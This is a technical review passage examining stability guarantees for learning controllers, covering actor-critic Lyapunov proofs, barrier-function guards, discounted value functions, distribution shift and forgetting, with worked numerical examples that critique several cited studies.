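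|z(0)| ≤ √((λ₁/λ₂)χ² − C/λ₃)

With λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 5, χ = 10 and C/λ₃ = 1, the error must start within √(10 − 1) = 3 to stay within 10. The theorem guarantees that it ends within √(λ₂C/(λ₁λ₃)) = √10, or about 3.2. A learner that starts with an error of 3 is therefore not guaranteed to improve.

A larger χ helps only up to a point, because C grows with it. If C/λ₃ grows with the fourth power of χ and equals 1 at χ = 10, the limits are:

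| Radius χ | Largest allowed initial error | Guaranteed final error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 22 | 5.0 | 15 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 28 |

No choice of χ allows an initial error above 5 in this example, and only the smallest region guarantees a real improvement.

The ratio λ₂/λ₁ depends on the learning rates, and is 10 if they lie between 0.1 and 1. In Makumi and colleagues' simulations, the identifier's learning rates start at 0.02, which makes the ratio 50, so the initial error must be below about a seventh of χ even if C is zero.

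An engineer cannot check the condition by measurement. She can compute only one of the errors in z, the observer's error in the state, because the drift and the ideal weights are unknown. She can assume bounds on the others, but these may be large. If the observer's estimate of the drift started at zero in the first simulation, its initial error of about 10.6 would alone require χ to exceed 75, and the bounds would have to hold for every network whose weights lie within that distance of the ideal ones. The theorem is therefore unlikely to explain why the simulation worked.

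The separate actor-critic theorem, which covers the physical state, has a similar restriction. In the small system with a critic learning rate of 1, its Lyapunov function 3x² + ½c̃² + ½ã² lies between ½|z|² and 3|z|², where z now consists of x and the two weight errors. To guarantee that z stays within a radius r, the system has to start within r/√6, about 0.41r. An actor and a critic that both start at 2 instead of 3 have a combined error of 1.41, so r must be at least 3.5, even if the state starts at the target. The features must then fit the value function for deviations up to 3.5, so poor initial weights enlarge the set of states that the designer has to cover.

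The gap between the two radii also matters for gusts. After a gust, the guarantee has to be applied again from the aircraft's new state, so a gust can void it even if the aircraft stays inside the operating region.

### A controller changes the states it visits

The controller itself can also lead the system into new states. Engineers often train a network on data recorded while an existing controller keeps the system stable, then let the network control the system. The system now follows different trajectories from those in the data. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, calls the resulting loss of performance the action error and distinguishes it from the bias that noise introduces into training data recorded under feedback.

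Lippi's analysis follows the sensitivity Sₖ, the derivative of the state at step k with respect to the network's weights:

Sₖ₊₁ = ΦSₖ + Λ

Here Φ describes how the controlled system carries a deviation from one step to the next, and Λ describes how a change in the weights alters the next state through the control input. If Φ and Λ are constant and all eigenvalues of Φ are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the sensitivity settles, and a weight error θ̃ shifts the state by about

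Δx = (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

In a system with one state variable and Φ = 0.9, a weight error that displaces the state by 0.01 at each step eventually shifts it by 0.1. With Φ = 0.99 the shift is 1, so systems that respond slowly amplify small network errors the most. The shift is bounded, but the theorem doesn't show that it is small enough to keep the state in the region where the network is accurate.

The derivation is local, and it treats Φ as constant although Φ changes along a real trajectory. Lippi requires stability for each fixed value of Φ, which doesn't guarantee stability when Φ changes. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose both have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so applying either one repeatedly makes every deviation shrink to zero. Alternating between them, however, can multiply a deviation by about 4.5 every two steps. Lippi acknowledges that changing Jacobians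 require a stronger argument, such as incremental stability or a limit on how much they vary.

The experiment uses a simulated one-state version of the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear spring model:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.05xₖ + 0.15xₖ³ + uₖ + noise

Lippi first trains a network with eight hidden neurons on data from a conventional feedback controller tracking a sine wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 steps. At this amplitude the cubic term never adds much more than 0.004, so the data contain little information about it. Lippi then adds the network's output to the conventional controller's and switches to a much larger reference signal. The conventional controller is also unreliable there. With a reference of zero and no noise, it brings the state back only from deviations below about 1.9, because beyond that the cubic term is stronger than the controller's correction.

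With the weights frozen, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. Lippi averaged the results over the other 36:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Same, with a learning rate that is too low | 0.71 |
| Same, with a high learning rate and no limit on the gradient | 19.3 |

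An error of 19.3 corresponds to a typical deviation of 4.4 radians, close to the simulated joint's limit of 5. Learning too slowly did worse on average than not learning at all, though the variance of about 14 suggests that a few very bad runs caused this. The averages exclude the runs in which the frozen network failed, so they don't show how well continued learning would have worked in those runs.

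Lippi also removed the noise-induced bias from the training data with an established identification method. The network still failed when frozen, with an error of 0.212 and a 48 percent distortion of the amplitude. Lippi concludes that deployment itself shifts the states. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the reference signal changed at the same time to a larger sine wave, which causes larger deviations whatever the network does. Isolating the network's own effect would require deploying it on the original sine wave. A classical adaptive controller that is linear in its weights reached an error of 0.0062, nearly as low as that of the learning network. A designer who suspected a cubic term could have added x³ as a feature, so the controller's remaining error is not evidence against linear designs in general.

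The study concerns supervised learning, so it includes no critic whose own training data would shift along with the states.

### Deep reinforcement learning under new workloads

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested deep reinforcement learning under changed inputs in a system with no proven stability guarantee. Every 15 seconds, the controller decides how many copies of a web service to run, between one and ten. Too many copies cost money and too few make the service slow. They trained six algorithms with five random seeds each on traffic that follows a random walk, then ran the policies without further learning on five other traffic patterns. They compared the policies with a simple rule that adjusts the number of copies to keep processor use near 70 percent.

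The table shows violations of the service standard (slow responses or too many errors), with the standard deviation across seeds for the learned policies. PPO and SAC are widely used algorithms.

| Controller | Training traffic | Bursts | One sudden spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 19.1 ± 17.8 |
| SAC | 1.9 ± 2.5 | 8.1 ± 7.5 | 18.9 ± 24.6 |

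All three had no violations on constant, periodic and steadily rising traffic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO transfers to these patterns but fails to extrapolate to bursts and spikes. The results hardly support the claim about bursts and spikes. PPO's violations rose from 12.6 on its training traffic to 13.7, a change far smaller than the variation between seeds. SAC shows a clearer increase, but its results on the spike also vary widely.

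The fixed rule involves no training, yet it had almost three times as many violations on bursts as on the random walk, so bursty traffic is harder in itself. A fair measure of distribution shift would therefore compare each policy with one trained on bursts. The spike pattern stays between 80 and 240 requests a minute, within the training range of 30 to 250. Only the speed of the change was new, so checking whether each request rate lies within the training range would not have detected the shift.

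Two other algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, failed badly even on the training traffic, so distribution shift can't explain their results. DDPG always settled on a single copy of the service. Its output was constant and the number of copies bounded, but the service was overloaded on every pattern except constant traffic. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these algorithms did poorly because their continuous outputs had to be converted into whole numbers, and that 50,000 training steps may have been too few. The counts need some caution, because the table for DDPG contains values up to 989, which is impossible if each of the 240 steps in an evaluation counts at most once.

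### Staying where the data are

If a learned model is reliable only near its training data, the controller can try to keep the system there. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that forbidding actions that are rare in the data for the current state can fail, because the allowed actions can still lead to a state from which the system can't stay near the data.

In a small case of Kang and colleagues' example, the state is an integer, an action is a step along the number line, and the reward equals the step, so moving right earns more. The data contain steps to the left from 0 and −1, staying put at −2, and steps to the right from 0 and 1. Each of these five state-action pairs is a sixth of the data. The last sixth comes from state 2, spread evenly over 100 different actions, so each is only 1/600 of the data. A planner that starts at 0, plans two steps ahead and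 allows only pairs with a share of at least 1/6 will go right twice. It will then be at 2, where every action is below that threshold. Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because Kang and colleagues can construct such a dataset for any planning horizon.

Their remedy is a function G of state and action that looks at the whole future. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data and s′ the state that follows. G has to satisfy two conditions:

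G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a), and for every (s, a) there is a next action a′ with G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a)

If G starts at or below −log c, the second condition lets the controller keep it there, and the first condition then ensures that the density never falls below c. The least restrictive G is the negative log density at the rarest point the system passes through when the controller chooses actions to keep the lowest density as high as possible. In the example, G is log 600 for the step right from 0 and log 6 for the step left. With a threshold of c = 1/6, the controller goes left, where it can stay at −2 indefinitely, and gives up the reward on the right.

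The size of the permitted set depends on how the engineer collected the data. Kang and colleagues computed G for an unstable two-dimensional system. When the recorded actions were random around zero, the set in which the system could remain at high density was tiny. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, that set covered most of the high-density region.

G has to be learned as well, with an update much like Q-learning:

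G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of γG(s′, a′) }

This again bootstraps from a fixed dataset, which can make a critic diverge. The practical version uses deep networks with target networks and a penalty on low estimates for unfamiliar actions. The discount factor γ also weakens the theorem. Even with no learning error, the guaranteed density after t steps is only c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.002 after 100 steps and 10⁻¹⁵² after 500. Kang and colleagues give a bound without this decay for systems that soon settle into states where looking further ahead barely changes G.

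In the experiments, a planner with a learned model controlled a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the blood glucose of a simulated patient. Constraining the planner with G gave the highest median reward over five seeds on all three tasks, ahead of a plain density limit, a limit on the disagreement between several models, and no constraint. The choice of threshold mattered, because the hopping robot fell over with a loose one and stood still with a strict one, which kept it close to the data but didn't accomplish the task. Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method by running the controllers, a search that an engineer couldn't do with a real aircraft.

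High data density also does not bound the model's error, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. To use the permitted set as the operating region of a Lyapunov proof, a designer would have to show separately that the networks are accurate there.

### Guarding the boundary

A barrier function lets the designer choose the permitted states directly. The function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller must never let h fall faster than some multiple of h itself, so h has to stop falling as the state approaches the boundary. A guard replaces the actor's proposed input with the nearest one that satisfies this condition.

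For the small system dx/dt = x + u, suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 2 and h = 4 − x². With a multiple of 1, the condition is

−2x(x + u) ≥ −(4 − x²)

At x = 1.9, the guard requires u ≤ −1.8. If an untrained actor proposes u = 0, the guard applies −1.8 instead, but it leaves the optimal input of −5.7 unchanged. At x = 2, the guard requires u ≤ −2, so the deviation cannot grow, whatever weights the actor has.

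The guard must be designed with enough information about the drift. If the true drift is x + x³/2, it equals 6 at the boundary, so an input of −2 lets the state leave the safe set at a speed of 4. A designer who knows only that the drift never exceeds 7 on the safe set can require u ≤ −7 at the boundary, which works for both versions of the system. The actuator must also be able to deliver that input.

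*Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* combines such a guard with an actor and a critic for systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. A deep observer estimates the rest, and the guard must satisfy the condition for every state within a distance ε of the estimate. If the estimate is 1.9 and ε is 0.1, the true state may be 2, so the guard must require −2 rather than −1.8.

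This brings back the circularity, because the guard needs a bound ε on the observer's error, that bound needs a known compact set that contains the state, and the guard is supposed to supply that set. In the proposed solution, the designer first shows that the controlled system stays in a larger compact set for any choice of ε. The designer then calculates the observer's error bound on that larger set and uses this bound as ε to keep the state in the smaller safe set.

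The order of the steps removes the circularity, but the first stage is again a Lyapunov argument that restricts the initial errors, including the unknown weight errors of the actor, the critic and the observer. The argument also requires high enough gains and informative enough data. So in this design, unlike in the small example, where the state is known, the proof of safety still depends on the learner. The safe set must also contain a ball of radius ε around the first estimate, and a poor observer can make ε too large for that.

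The proof assumes that the input affects h at every safe state, which is too strong. A smooth h on a bounded safe set has a maximum inside the set, where its slope is zero and the input has no immediate effect on it. In the small example, this happens at x = 0. The guard needs to influence h only near the boundary, so restricting the assumption to that area would probably repair the proof.

Separating safety from learning sacrifices some optimality. Earlier designs added a barrier term to the running cost, so the critic learned to avoid the boundary. Here the critic learns the optimal policy for the problem without the safe set, and the guard overrides that policy where necessary. The guard's largest possible correction enters the Lyapunov inequality as a constant, like an approximation error, and enlarges the ball in which the state and the weights are guaranteed to end up. Near the boundary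 the guard chooses the input, so even perfect training of the actor would not make that input optimal.

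## Does a policy frozen after training stay stable on a changed system?

Many controllers stop learning before they enter service. The actor's weights then stay fixed, so the policy can't adapt if the dynamics change. Whether the system stays stable depends on how much stability margin the policy had when training ended.

A Lyapunov function can measure that margin, but a trained critic may not be one. In the undiscounted problem of the first section, the optimal value function falls at exactly the rate of the running cost. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms discount future costs, however, and a discounted value function can rise even under the optimal policy.

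### When is a value function a Lyapunov function?

Let g be the stage cost, γ the discount factor and x⁺ the next state. The value function of a policy satisfies V(x) = g + γV(x⁺), which rearranges to

γ[V(x⁺) − V(x)] = (1 − γ)V(x) − g

V falls by the stage cost at every step when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1 it falls only at states where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x).

Take the system x⁺ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u². Without control, the state doubles at every step. The optimal value function has the form Px², and the Bellman equation gives

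P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), u = −[2γP/(1 + γP)]x, x⁺ = [2/(1 + γP)]x

The state shrinks only if γP exceeds 1, which requires γ to exceed 1/3. At γ = 0.2, P is about 2.24 and the optimal policy is u = −0.62x. Under this policy, the state follows x⁺ = 1.38x and grows by 38 percent per step.

This growth is optimal for the discounted cost. The policy u = −2x would bring the state to zero in one step, but its cost is 5x², compared with 2.24x² for the optimal policy. Control effort counts in full at the current step, while the future costs it avoids are multiplied by 0.2 for each step of delay.

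For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) uses rescaling to explain why a policy that is optimal for a discounted cost can leave the real system unstable. The discounted value function is always a Lyapunov function for a system whose next state is √γ times the real one. In an example with γ = 0.2, the rescaled system follows x⁺ = 0.62x and is stable, but the real system is unstable.

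A system can also be stable when its value function is not a Lyapunov function, so the lack of a Lyapunov function of this form does not prove instability. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) proves stability if V(x) is at most C times the smallest possible stage cost at x, with C below 1/(1 − γ). In the example above, this condition requires γ to exceed 0.75. Replacing the smallest possible stage cost with the one the optimal policy incurs lowers this bound to 1/3, which is the exact threshold for stability.

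With two state variables, even the improved test can be too strict. In one example, the original test establishes stability down to γ ≈ 0.846 and the improved test down to about 0.334, but the system is stable down to about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, the value function rises at some states, although every trajectory converges.

The gap is much wider in an example by de Brusse and colleagues, where the value function is a Lyapunov function only for γ of at least 0.97, while the controlled system is stable for every γ above 0.12. The system is also stable without control, but the optimal policy destabilises it for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. De Brusse and colleagues show that whenever the controlled system is stable, adding a suitable quadratic term to the discounted value function turns it into a Lyapunov function. The added term may be negative in some directions.

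If a learned critic's Bellman error is at most e in magnitude, its value is guaranteed to decrease only where g exceeds (1 − γ)V(x) + e. In the one-state example with γ = 0.5, g exceeds (1 − γ)V(x) by 0.86x², so an error of 0.01 removes the guarantee for deviations below about 0.11. A small critic error does not necessarily make the system unstable, but the critic then guarantees only that the state reaches a ball around the target.

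### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves semiglobal practical stability for general nonlinear systems. For any ball of starting states, however large, and any neighbourhood of the target, however small, the optimal policy brings every state in the ball into the neighbourhood if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The paper also proves stronger kinds of stability under stronger assumptions.

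The result needs a controllability condition, which bounds the optimal cost by a function of the distance from the target. It also needs detectability, which means roughly that the state cannot stay far from the target without incurring cost. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, a cost of u² alone fails detectability, because u = 0 incurs no cost while the state doubles at each step. For this case, Gaitsgory and colleagues use strict dissipativity instead and add the constraint |x| ≤ 1, which forces the controller to act. The resulting policy stabilises the system for γ above 0.5.

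*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to systems with random disturbances. It proves recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave it between visits.

How close to 1 the discount factor γ must be depends on the length of a control step. If a controller acts a hundred times a second on the earlier system dx/dt = x + u, with running cost 3x² + u², the discounted optimal policy stabilises the system only if γ exceeds about 0.96. A discount factor of 0.95 is therefore too low for this system, although it is ample for x⁺ = 2x + u, even though this system's state grows by only 1 percent per step without control.

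Setting γ very close to 1 could avoid the problem, but it makes learning harder. *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) gives a standard error bound for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to an estimate of the value function. If the stage cost lies between 0 and M and the first estimate is zero, the error after n iterations is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). Bringing this bound below 0.01M takes 8 iterations at γ = 0.5 and 917 at γ = 0.99. Temporal-difference learning also diverges most easily at high discount factors, as the two-state critic showed.

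If the discount factor has to stay low, the designer can accept a slightly suboptimal policy in exchange for stability. De Brusse and colleagues describe methods that search for a stabilising policy close to the discounted optimum. In the one-state example with γ = 0.2, u = −1.1x stabilises the system and has a cost of 2.64x², 18 percent higher than that of the optimal policy, which is unstable.

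### When the dynamics change

Suppose the system's coefficient is no longer 2 but some other value a, while the policy u = −kx stays the same. The state then follows x⁺ = (a − k)x and diverges once a exceeds k + 1. The same calculation shows how much of the input's effect the system can lose when a is still 2:

| Discount factor in training | Frozen policy | Next state on the original system | Policy fails once a exceeds | Tolerated loss of control effect |
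|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38x | 1.62 | none |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72x | 2.28 | 22% |
| 0.95 | −1.60x | 0.40x | 2.60 | 37% |
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38x | 2.62 | 38% |

Discounting reduces the stability margin long before it destabilises the original system. The policy trained at γ = 0.5 works well until a rises by 14 percent. Even undiscounted training does not protect against a failure as severe as the aircraft's 70 percent loss of control effectiveness.

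A larger margin raises the cost of normal operation. The policy u = −2x tolerates any a below 3 and a loss of half the control effect, but its undiscounted cost on the original system is 5x², 18 percent above the optimum of 4.24x². Training for the lowest expected cost on one fixed system penalizes this increase and does not reward the larger margin.

A frozen policy can also stay stable but have a much higher cost than necessary. At a = 2.2, the policy trained at γ = 0.5 still brings the state to zero, but its undiscounted cost is about 17x², compared with 5x² for the best policy for the changed system.

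For a nonlinear system, an engineer cannot read these limits off a formula, but a Lyapunov function can supply them. Suppose that on a model of the system, V falls by at least m(x) at each step. Then on the real system

V(real next state) − V(x) ≤ −m(x) + |V(real next state) − V(predicted next state)|

The certificate survives wherever the last term, the effect of the model error on V, is smaller than the decrease margin m(x).

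Under the policy trained at γ = 0.5, V = |x| falls by 0.28|x| per step on the original system. A change of d in the coefficient moves the next state by |d||x|, so V is still guaranteed to decrease for a between 1.72 and 2.28. The upper limit is exact, but the lower one is much too cautious because the policy works down to a = 0.28. The calculation uses only the size of a change, so it treats even a change that makes the system easier to control as harmful.

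If the error does not vanish at the target, the guarantee is again only UUB. For example, if a steady disturbance pushes the state by 0.1 at every step, the decrease exceeds the error only when |x| is above 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36.

### Certificates for neural policies

When the policy is a neural network, it is difficult to find a function V that falls at every step, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V.

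In 2020, Minghao Han and colleagues published an actor-critic method that trains a Lyapunov critic together with the policy. The policy's update includes a penalty if the critic's value does not fall, on average, over recorded transitions. This steers training towards stable behaviour without a model of the dynamics. But the value can still rise at some states when the average falls, and the transitions are recorded before the system changes.

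Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao took a stricter approach in 2019. Their method trains a controller and a neural Lyapunov function, then uses a solver to search the whole region, except a small ball around the target, for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. It adds any violations to the training data and repeats the process until the solver establishes that none remain, up to a numerical tolerance. The resulting proof applies only to the equations given to the solver.

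Requiring V to fall at every step can be stricter than necessary. In 2025, Kehan Long, Jorge Cortés and Nikolay Atanasov proposed a generalised Lyapunov function for reinforcement-learning policies. They add a learned correction to the policy's value function, much as de Brusse and colleagues add a quadratic term, and require the sum to fall only on average over several steps.

The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) from the previous section shows why this helps. It doubles the distance from the target in one step when the state is (0, 1), so V = |x| is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. But after five steps, the distance is at most 63 percent of its initial value from any starting state, which proves convergence.

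Such a five-step certificate also has a margin, and changes in the dynamics accumulate over the five steps. If both diagonal entries rise from 0.5 to 0.57, the five-step decrease is no longer guaranteed. The system remains stable until they reach 1, which could be proved with a longer window. Losing a certificate is therefore a reason to re-examine the policy, but the policy may still work.

The value of a certificate also depends on whether someone proved the decrease over the whole region or only checked it at sampled states. Suppose a neural policy for dx/dt = x + u behaves like u = −3x for deviations up to 2, except in an interval of width 0.002 just above x = 1. There the network's output changes so sharply that it pushes the state upwards. The quarter of starting states that lie above the interval move down to it and get stuck. The interval covers only 0.05 percent of the region, so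 there is about a 22 percent chance that 3,000 random test states all miss it.

Checking that a Lyapunov function decreases at more sampled states lowers the risk of missing a violation, but sampling alone can't remove it. If the designer also knows how fast the decrease can change between neighbouring states, a large enough decrease at every point of a fine grid proves that the function decreases between the points too. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six, so formal verification is most practical for small systems. Published "certificates" for larger systems may rest on sampled checks, which are evidence of stability but don't prove it.

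### From an approximate model to the real system

A certificate verified on a model must also hold on the real system. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for policies learned with an approximate model. It considers random systems, where the aim is to bring the distribution of states close to a target distribution. Matching only the average would not be enough, since a robot's average speed, for example, does not determine how often it exceeds a speed limit.

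In this formulation, the policy receives parameters ω that describe the current state distribution, such as its mean and spread, and the stage cost measures how much that distribution differs from the target. Although individual states are random, the distribution evolves deterministically, so one can use a Lyapunov function of ω to prove that it converges.

Let Û be the optimal value function computed with the approximate model, without discounting, and U the true one. The designer checks that Û falls by at least σ(ω) when the model predicts the next parameters. On the real system, U then satisfies

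U(next ω) − U(ω) ≤ −σ(ω) + Δ_f + 2Δ_U

Δ_f is the largest change in U caused by the model's error in the next parameters. Δ_U is the largest difference between Û and U, and it counts twice because the inequality replaces Û with U at both the current and the next parameters. U must fall wherever σ(ω) exceeds the total error. If the error is zero, or shrinks fast enough towards the target, the distribution converges to the target itself.

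The theorem assumes that the real system never leaves the operating region. This is already a form of boundedness, so the theorem proves only which part of the region the distribution moves toward. The error bounds must also hold everywhere in the region, but bounds estimated from data hold only with some probability.

The inequality can be loose, as the model x⁺ = 2x + u shows. Suppose the real coefficient of x is 2.3, the policy is the undiscounted optimum for the model, and the region is |x| ≤ 1. The margin σ is 3.62x². Δ_f is about 1.75 and Δ_U about 1.24, so the total error is 4.22, which exceeds the margin at every state in the region. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee stability, although the real system follows x⁺ = 0.68x and converges quickly.

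Most of the excess comes from comparing two different value functions. Using Û as the Lyapunov function on both systems removes the term 2Δ_U. The effect of the model error is then 1.35x², which is well below the margin, so convergence to zero is proved. Shen and colleagues also give a theorem of this more direct kind. It requires only an estimate of how much a chosen Lyapunov function decreases on the real system and a bound on the error of that estimate.

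A deployed policy cannot observe the state distribution and has to estimate it, for example from recent measurements, which adds another error term. Shen and colleagues computed all these terms for a system with one state variable. This required the true model, and the system settled in much smaller sets than the theorems guarantee.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. With distribution estimates, a reward for matching the target and a limit on speeding, SAC brought the robot's speed distribution to a distance of 0.13 from the target. With the limit alone, the distance was 0.73. The tests varied the sensor noise, as training had, but did not change the robot's dynamics. Shen and colleagues did not compute certificates for these policies, so the experiment supports the training method but not the transfer theorem.

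All of their certificates apply to one fixed policy, and they state that stability during policy updates and exploration needs additional analysis. Certifying each new policy separately would not guarantee long-run stability, because the certified margins could shrink towards zero as learning continues. The policy that learning converges to might then have no margin.

### Bounds on the return

Reinforcement-learning researchers more often bound the loss of return, the discounted total of rewards. Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R and that the distribution of next states changes by at most δ in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Values differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ) between states, so one step on the changed system alters the expected return by at most 2γRδ/(1 − γ). Adding this up over all future steps gives

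loss of return ≤ 2γRδ/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss in return is 198. The largest possible return is 100. If rewards are never negative, the bound is almost twice the largest possible loss, so it rules out nothing. If rewards can be as low as −1, two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) find the same coefficient in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, where they steer a frozen policy towards a new goal. Their bound on the return includes a penalty for departing from the frozen policy, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 at γ = 0.99. They call the bound loose and use it only to describe the trade-off qualitatively. Their main experiments change the goal but not the dynamics.

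The bound is loose partly because of how it is derived, but a small shift can still greatly reduce the return. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the change adds a 1 percent chance per step of falling into a state with no further reward. The return drops from 100 to about 50. With rewards between 0 and 1, no shift of this size can cause a larger drop.

Total variation is also a poor measure for systems with little randomness. If the coefficient of x in x⁺ = 2x + u changes from 2 to 2.01, the predicted and real next states are different points, so δ is 1, its maximum, however close together they are. The bound becomes 19,800, even though the Lyapunov margin of any stable policy in the table above is easily large enough to tolerate the change.

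Even a tight bound on the return would not guarantee that the physical state stays safe. Suppose an aircraft that has changed since training flies perfectly for 500 steps, which is five seconds at 100 control steps per second, and then crashes. If the reward is 1 per step before the crash and 0 afterwards, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the crash lowers the return only from 100 to 99.3.

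## Does a controller that keeps learning stay stable when the dynamics change?

Unlike a frozen policy, a controller that keeps learning can adapt when the dynamics change. The standard stability proofs assume fixed dynamics, so they do not show that it will. The proofs can be extended to slow changes, in which case the learner follows the system with a lag. Sudden changes and changes in parts of the system that the model leaves out are harder to cover.

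### Where the proof assumes fixed dynamics

The identifier proof by Makumi and colleagues uses this assumption in a single line. The weight error is θ̃ = θ* − θ, and they set its rate of change to −dθ/dt, which is correct only if the ideal weights θ* are constant. If the system changes, its ideal weights generally change too, and

dθ̃/dt = dθ*/dt − dθ/dt

Suppose that the weight error would otherwise decay at rate λ, and that the ideal weights never move faster than d. Then

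|θ̃(t)| ≤ |θ̃(0)|e^(−λt) + (d/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

With λ = 2 and d = 0.1, the error settles within 0.05. This is input-to-state stability (ISS), where the input is the speed at which the dynamics change.

The designer can't choose λ freely, because it is roughly the learning rate times the decay coefficient in the Lyapunov inequality. Makumi and colleagues' simulations start with a learning rate of 0.02, so even a decay coefficient of 2 would give λ = 0.04. The same drift could then leave an error of 2.5.

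A steady physical change can also make the ideal weights change at a very uneven rate. Suppose the small system's control input loses 7 percentage points of its effectiveness per second, until only 30 percent remains. The ideal critic weight rises from 3 to 23.6, at about 0.3 per second at first and 10 per second by the end. A proof with a single constant d has to use the larger rate. The actor-critic proof also has to account for V*, which now changes even when the state doesn't.

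After an abrupt change, the analysis must restart with a larger initial error. Suppose the drift jumps from x to 4x while the policy is u = −3x. The deviation then grows until the learner has partly adapted. Assume that the identifier's error decays at rate λ and that the actor and critic always match the current model. With λ = 2, the deviation peaks 6 percent above its value at the jump. With λ = 0.1 it triples, and with λ = 0.05 it grows almost tenfold, which could take the state of a nonlinear system out of the operating region. The theorem covers such a jump only if the new errors are within the range it permits for initial errors, and the designer can't check whether they are.

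### What forgetting and leakage contribute

Least squares without forgetting gives old and new measurements equal weight. Song and Iannelli (2024), in *The Role of Identification in Data-Driven Policy Iteration*, combine it with policy iteration for linear systems that don't change. Let H be the matrix of information that the learner has accumulated from its states and inputs. Between times T and t, the model error is multiplied by

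H(T)H(t)⁻¹

For a fixed system, this factor can only help. Song and Iannelli use it to prove an ISS-type result without assuming excitation, by treating the missing information as a disturbance. But if the system changes at time T, a large H(T) slows the learner's correction. With one unknown weight, halving the new error takes as much information as the learner has collected since it started. After an hour of flight, that takes at least another hour, and longer if the state has settled, because the data then carry less information.

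Forgetting solves this problem by giving old data less weight, but it makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. Take a learner that measures a drifting coefficient directly, with white noise of intensity 0.04, and forgets at rate β. If the coefficient drifts at 0.1 per second, the errors are:

| Forgetting rate β | Lag | Typical error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
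| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A rate of 1 is best here, but a faster drift would need a higher rate, and the designer rarely knows in advance how fast the dynamics will drift.

Makumi and colleagues reduce the forgetting rate as the largest learning rate approaches a preset limit κ₀, and stop forgetting at the limit. This keeps the learning rates bounded, but it also limits how well the learner can follow a change. For the identifier mx, with a maximum forgetting rate of 1 and κ₀ = 10, the lag behind the same drift is 0.11 when the deviation stays around 1, but 1.1 when it stays around 0.1. Good control therefore makes a change harder to detect, as it did with persistence of excitation.

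Leakage keeps the weights bounded without new information, but it pulls them towards zero and not towards their new ideal values. Suppose the true drift has become 2x and the leakage gain is 0.1. The identifier's weight then settles where

x²(2 − m) = 0.1m

As the deviation shrinks, so does m, and the policy weakens. If the actor and the critic match the model, the feedback gain falls to 2 when m reaches 0.25, and a gain of 2 is just enough to cancel the drift. The deviation therefore settles at about 0.12 instead of zero. Without leakage, the identifier would keep what it had learned, and the deviation would vanish.

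### How an outdated model misleads the critic

As the section on Lyapunov design showed, a wrong model adds a term to the Bellman error. For a model f̂ and a true drift f, this term is

Wᵀ∇φ(f̂ − f)

where W contains the ideal critic weights and φ the critic's features. Wᵀ∇φ is the slope of the approximate value function, so a model error matters most where it points in a direction in which the value changes quickly.

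This term is missing from the formula that Makumi and colleagues use in their proof and from the rest of the proof. The regressor contains the model's prediction, but the regressor is multiplied by the critic's weight error, so it contributes nothing once the critic's weights are right. The formula's remainder contains only errors from the choice of features, and the constant l in the final inequality depends on the bounds for the value function's approximation. Makumi and colleagues write that a more accurate model gives a more accurate policy, but their inequality doesn't quantify the improvement.

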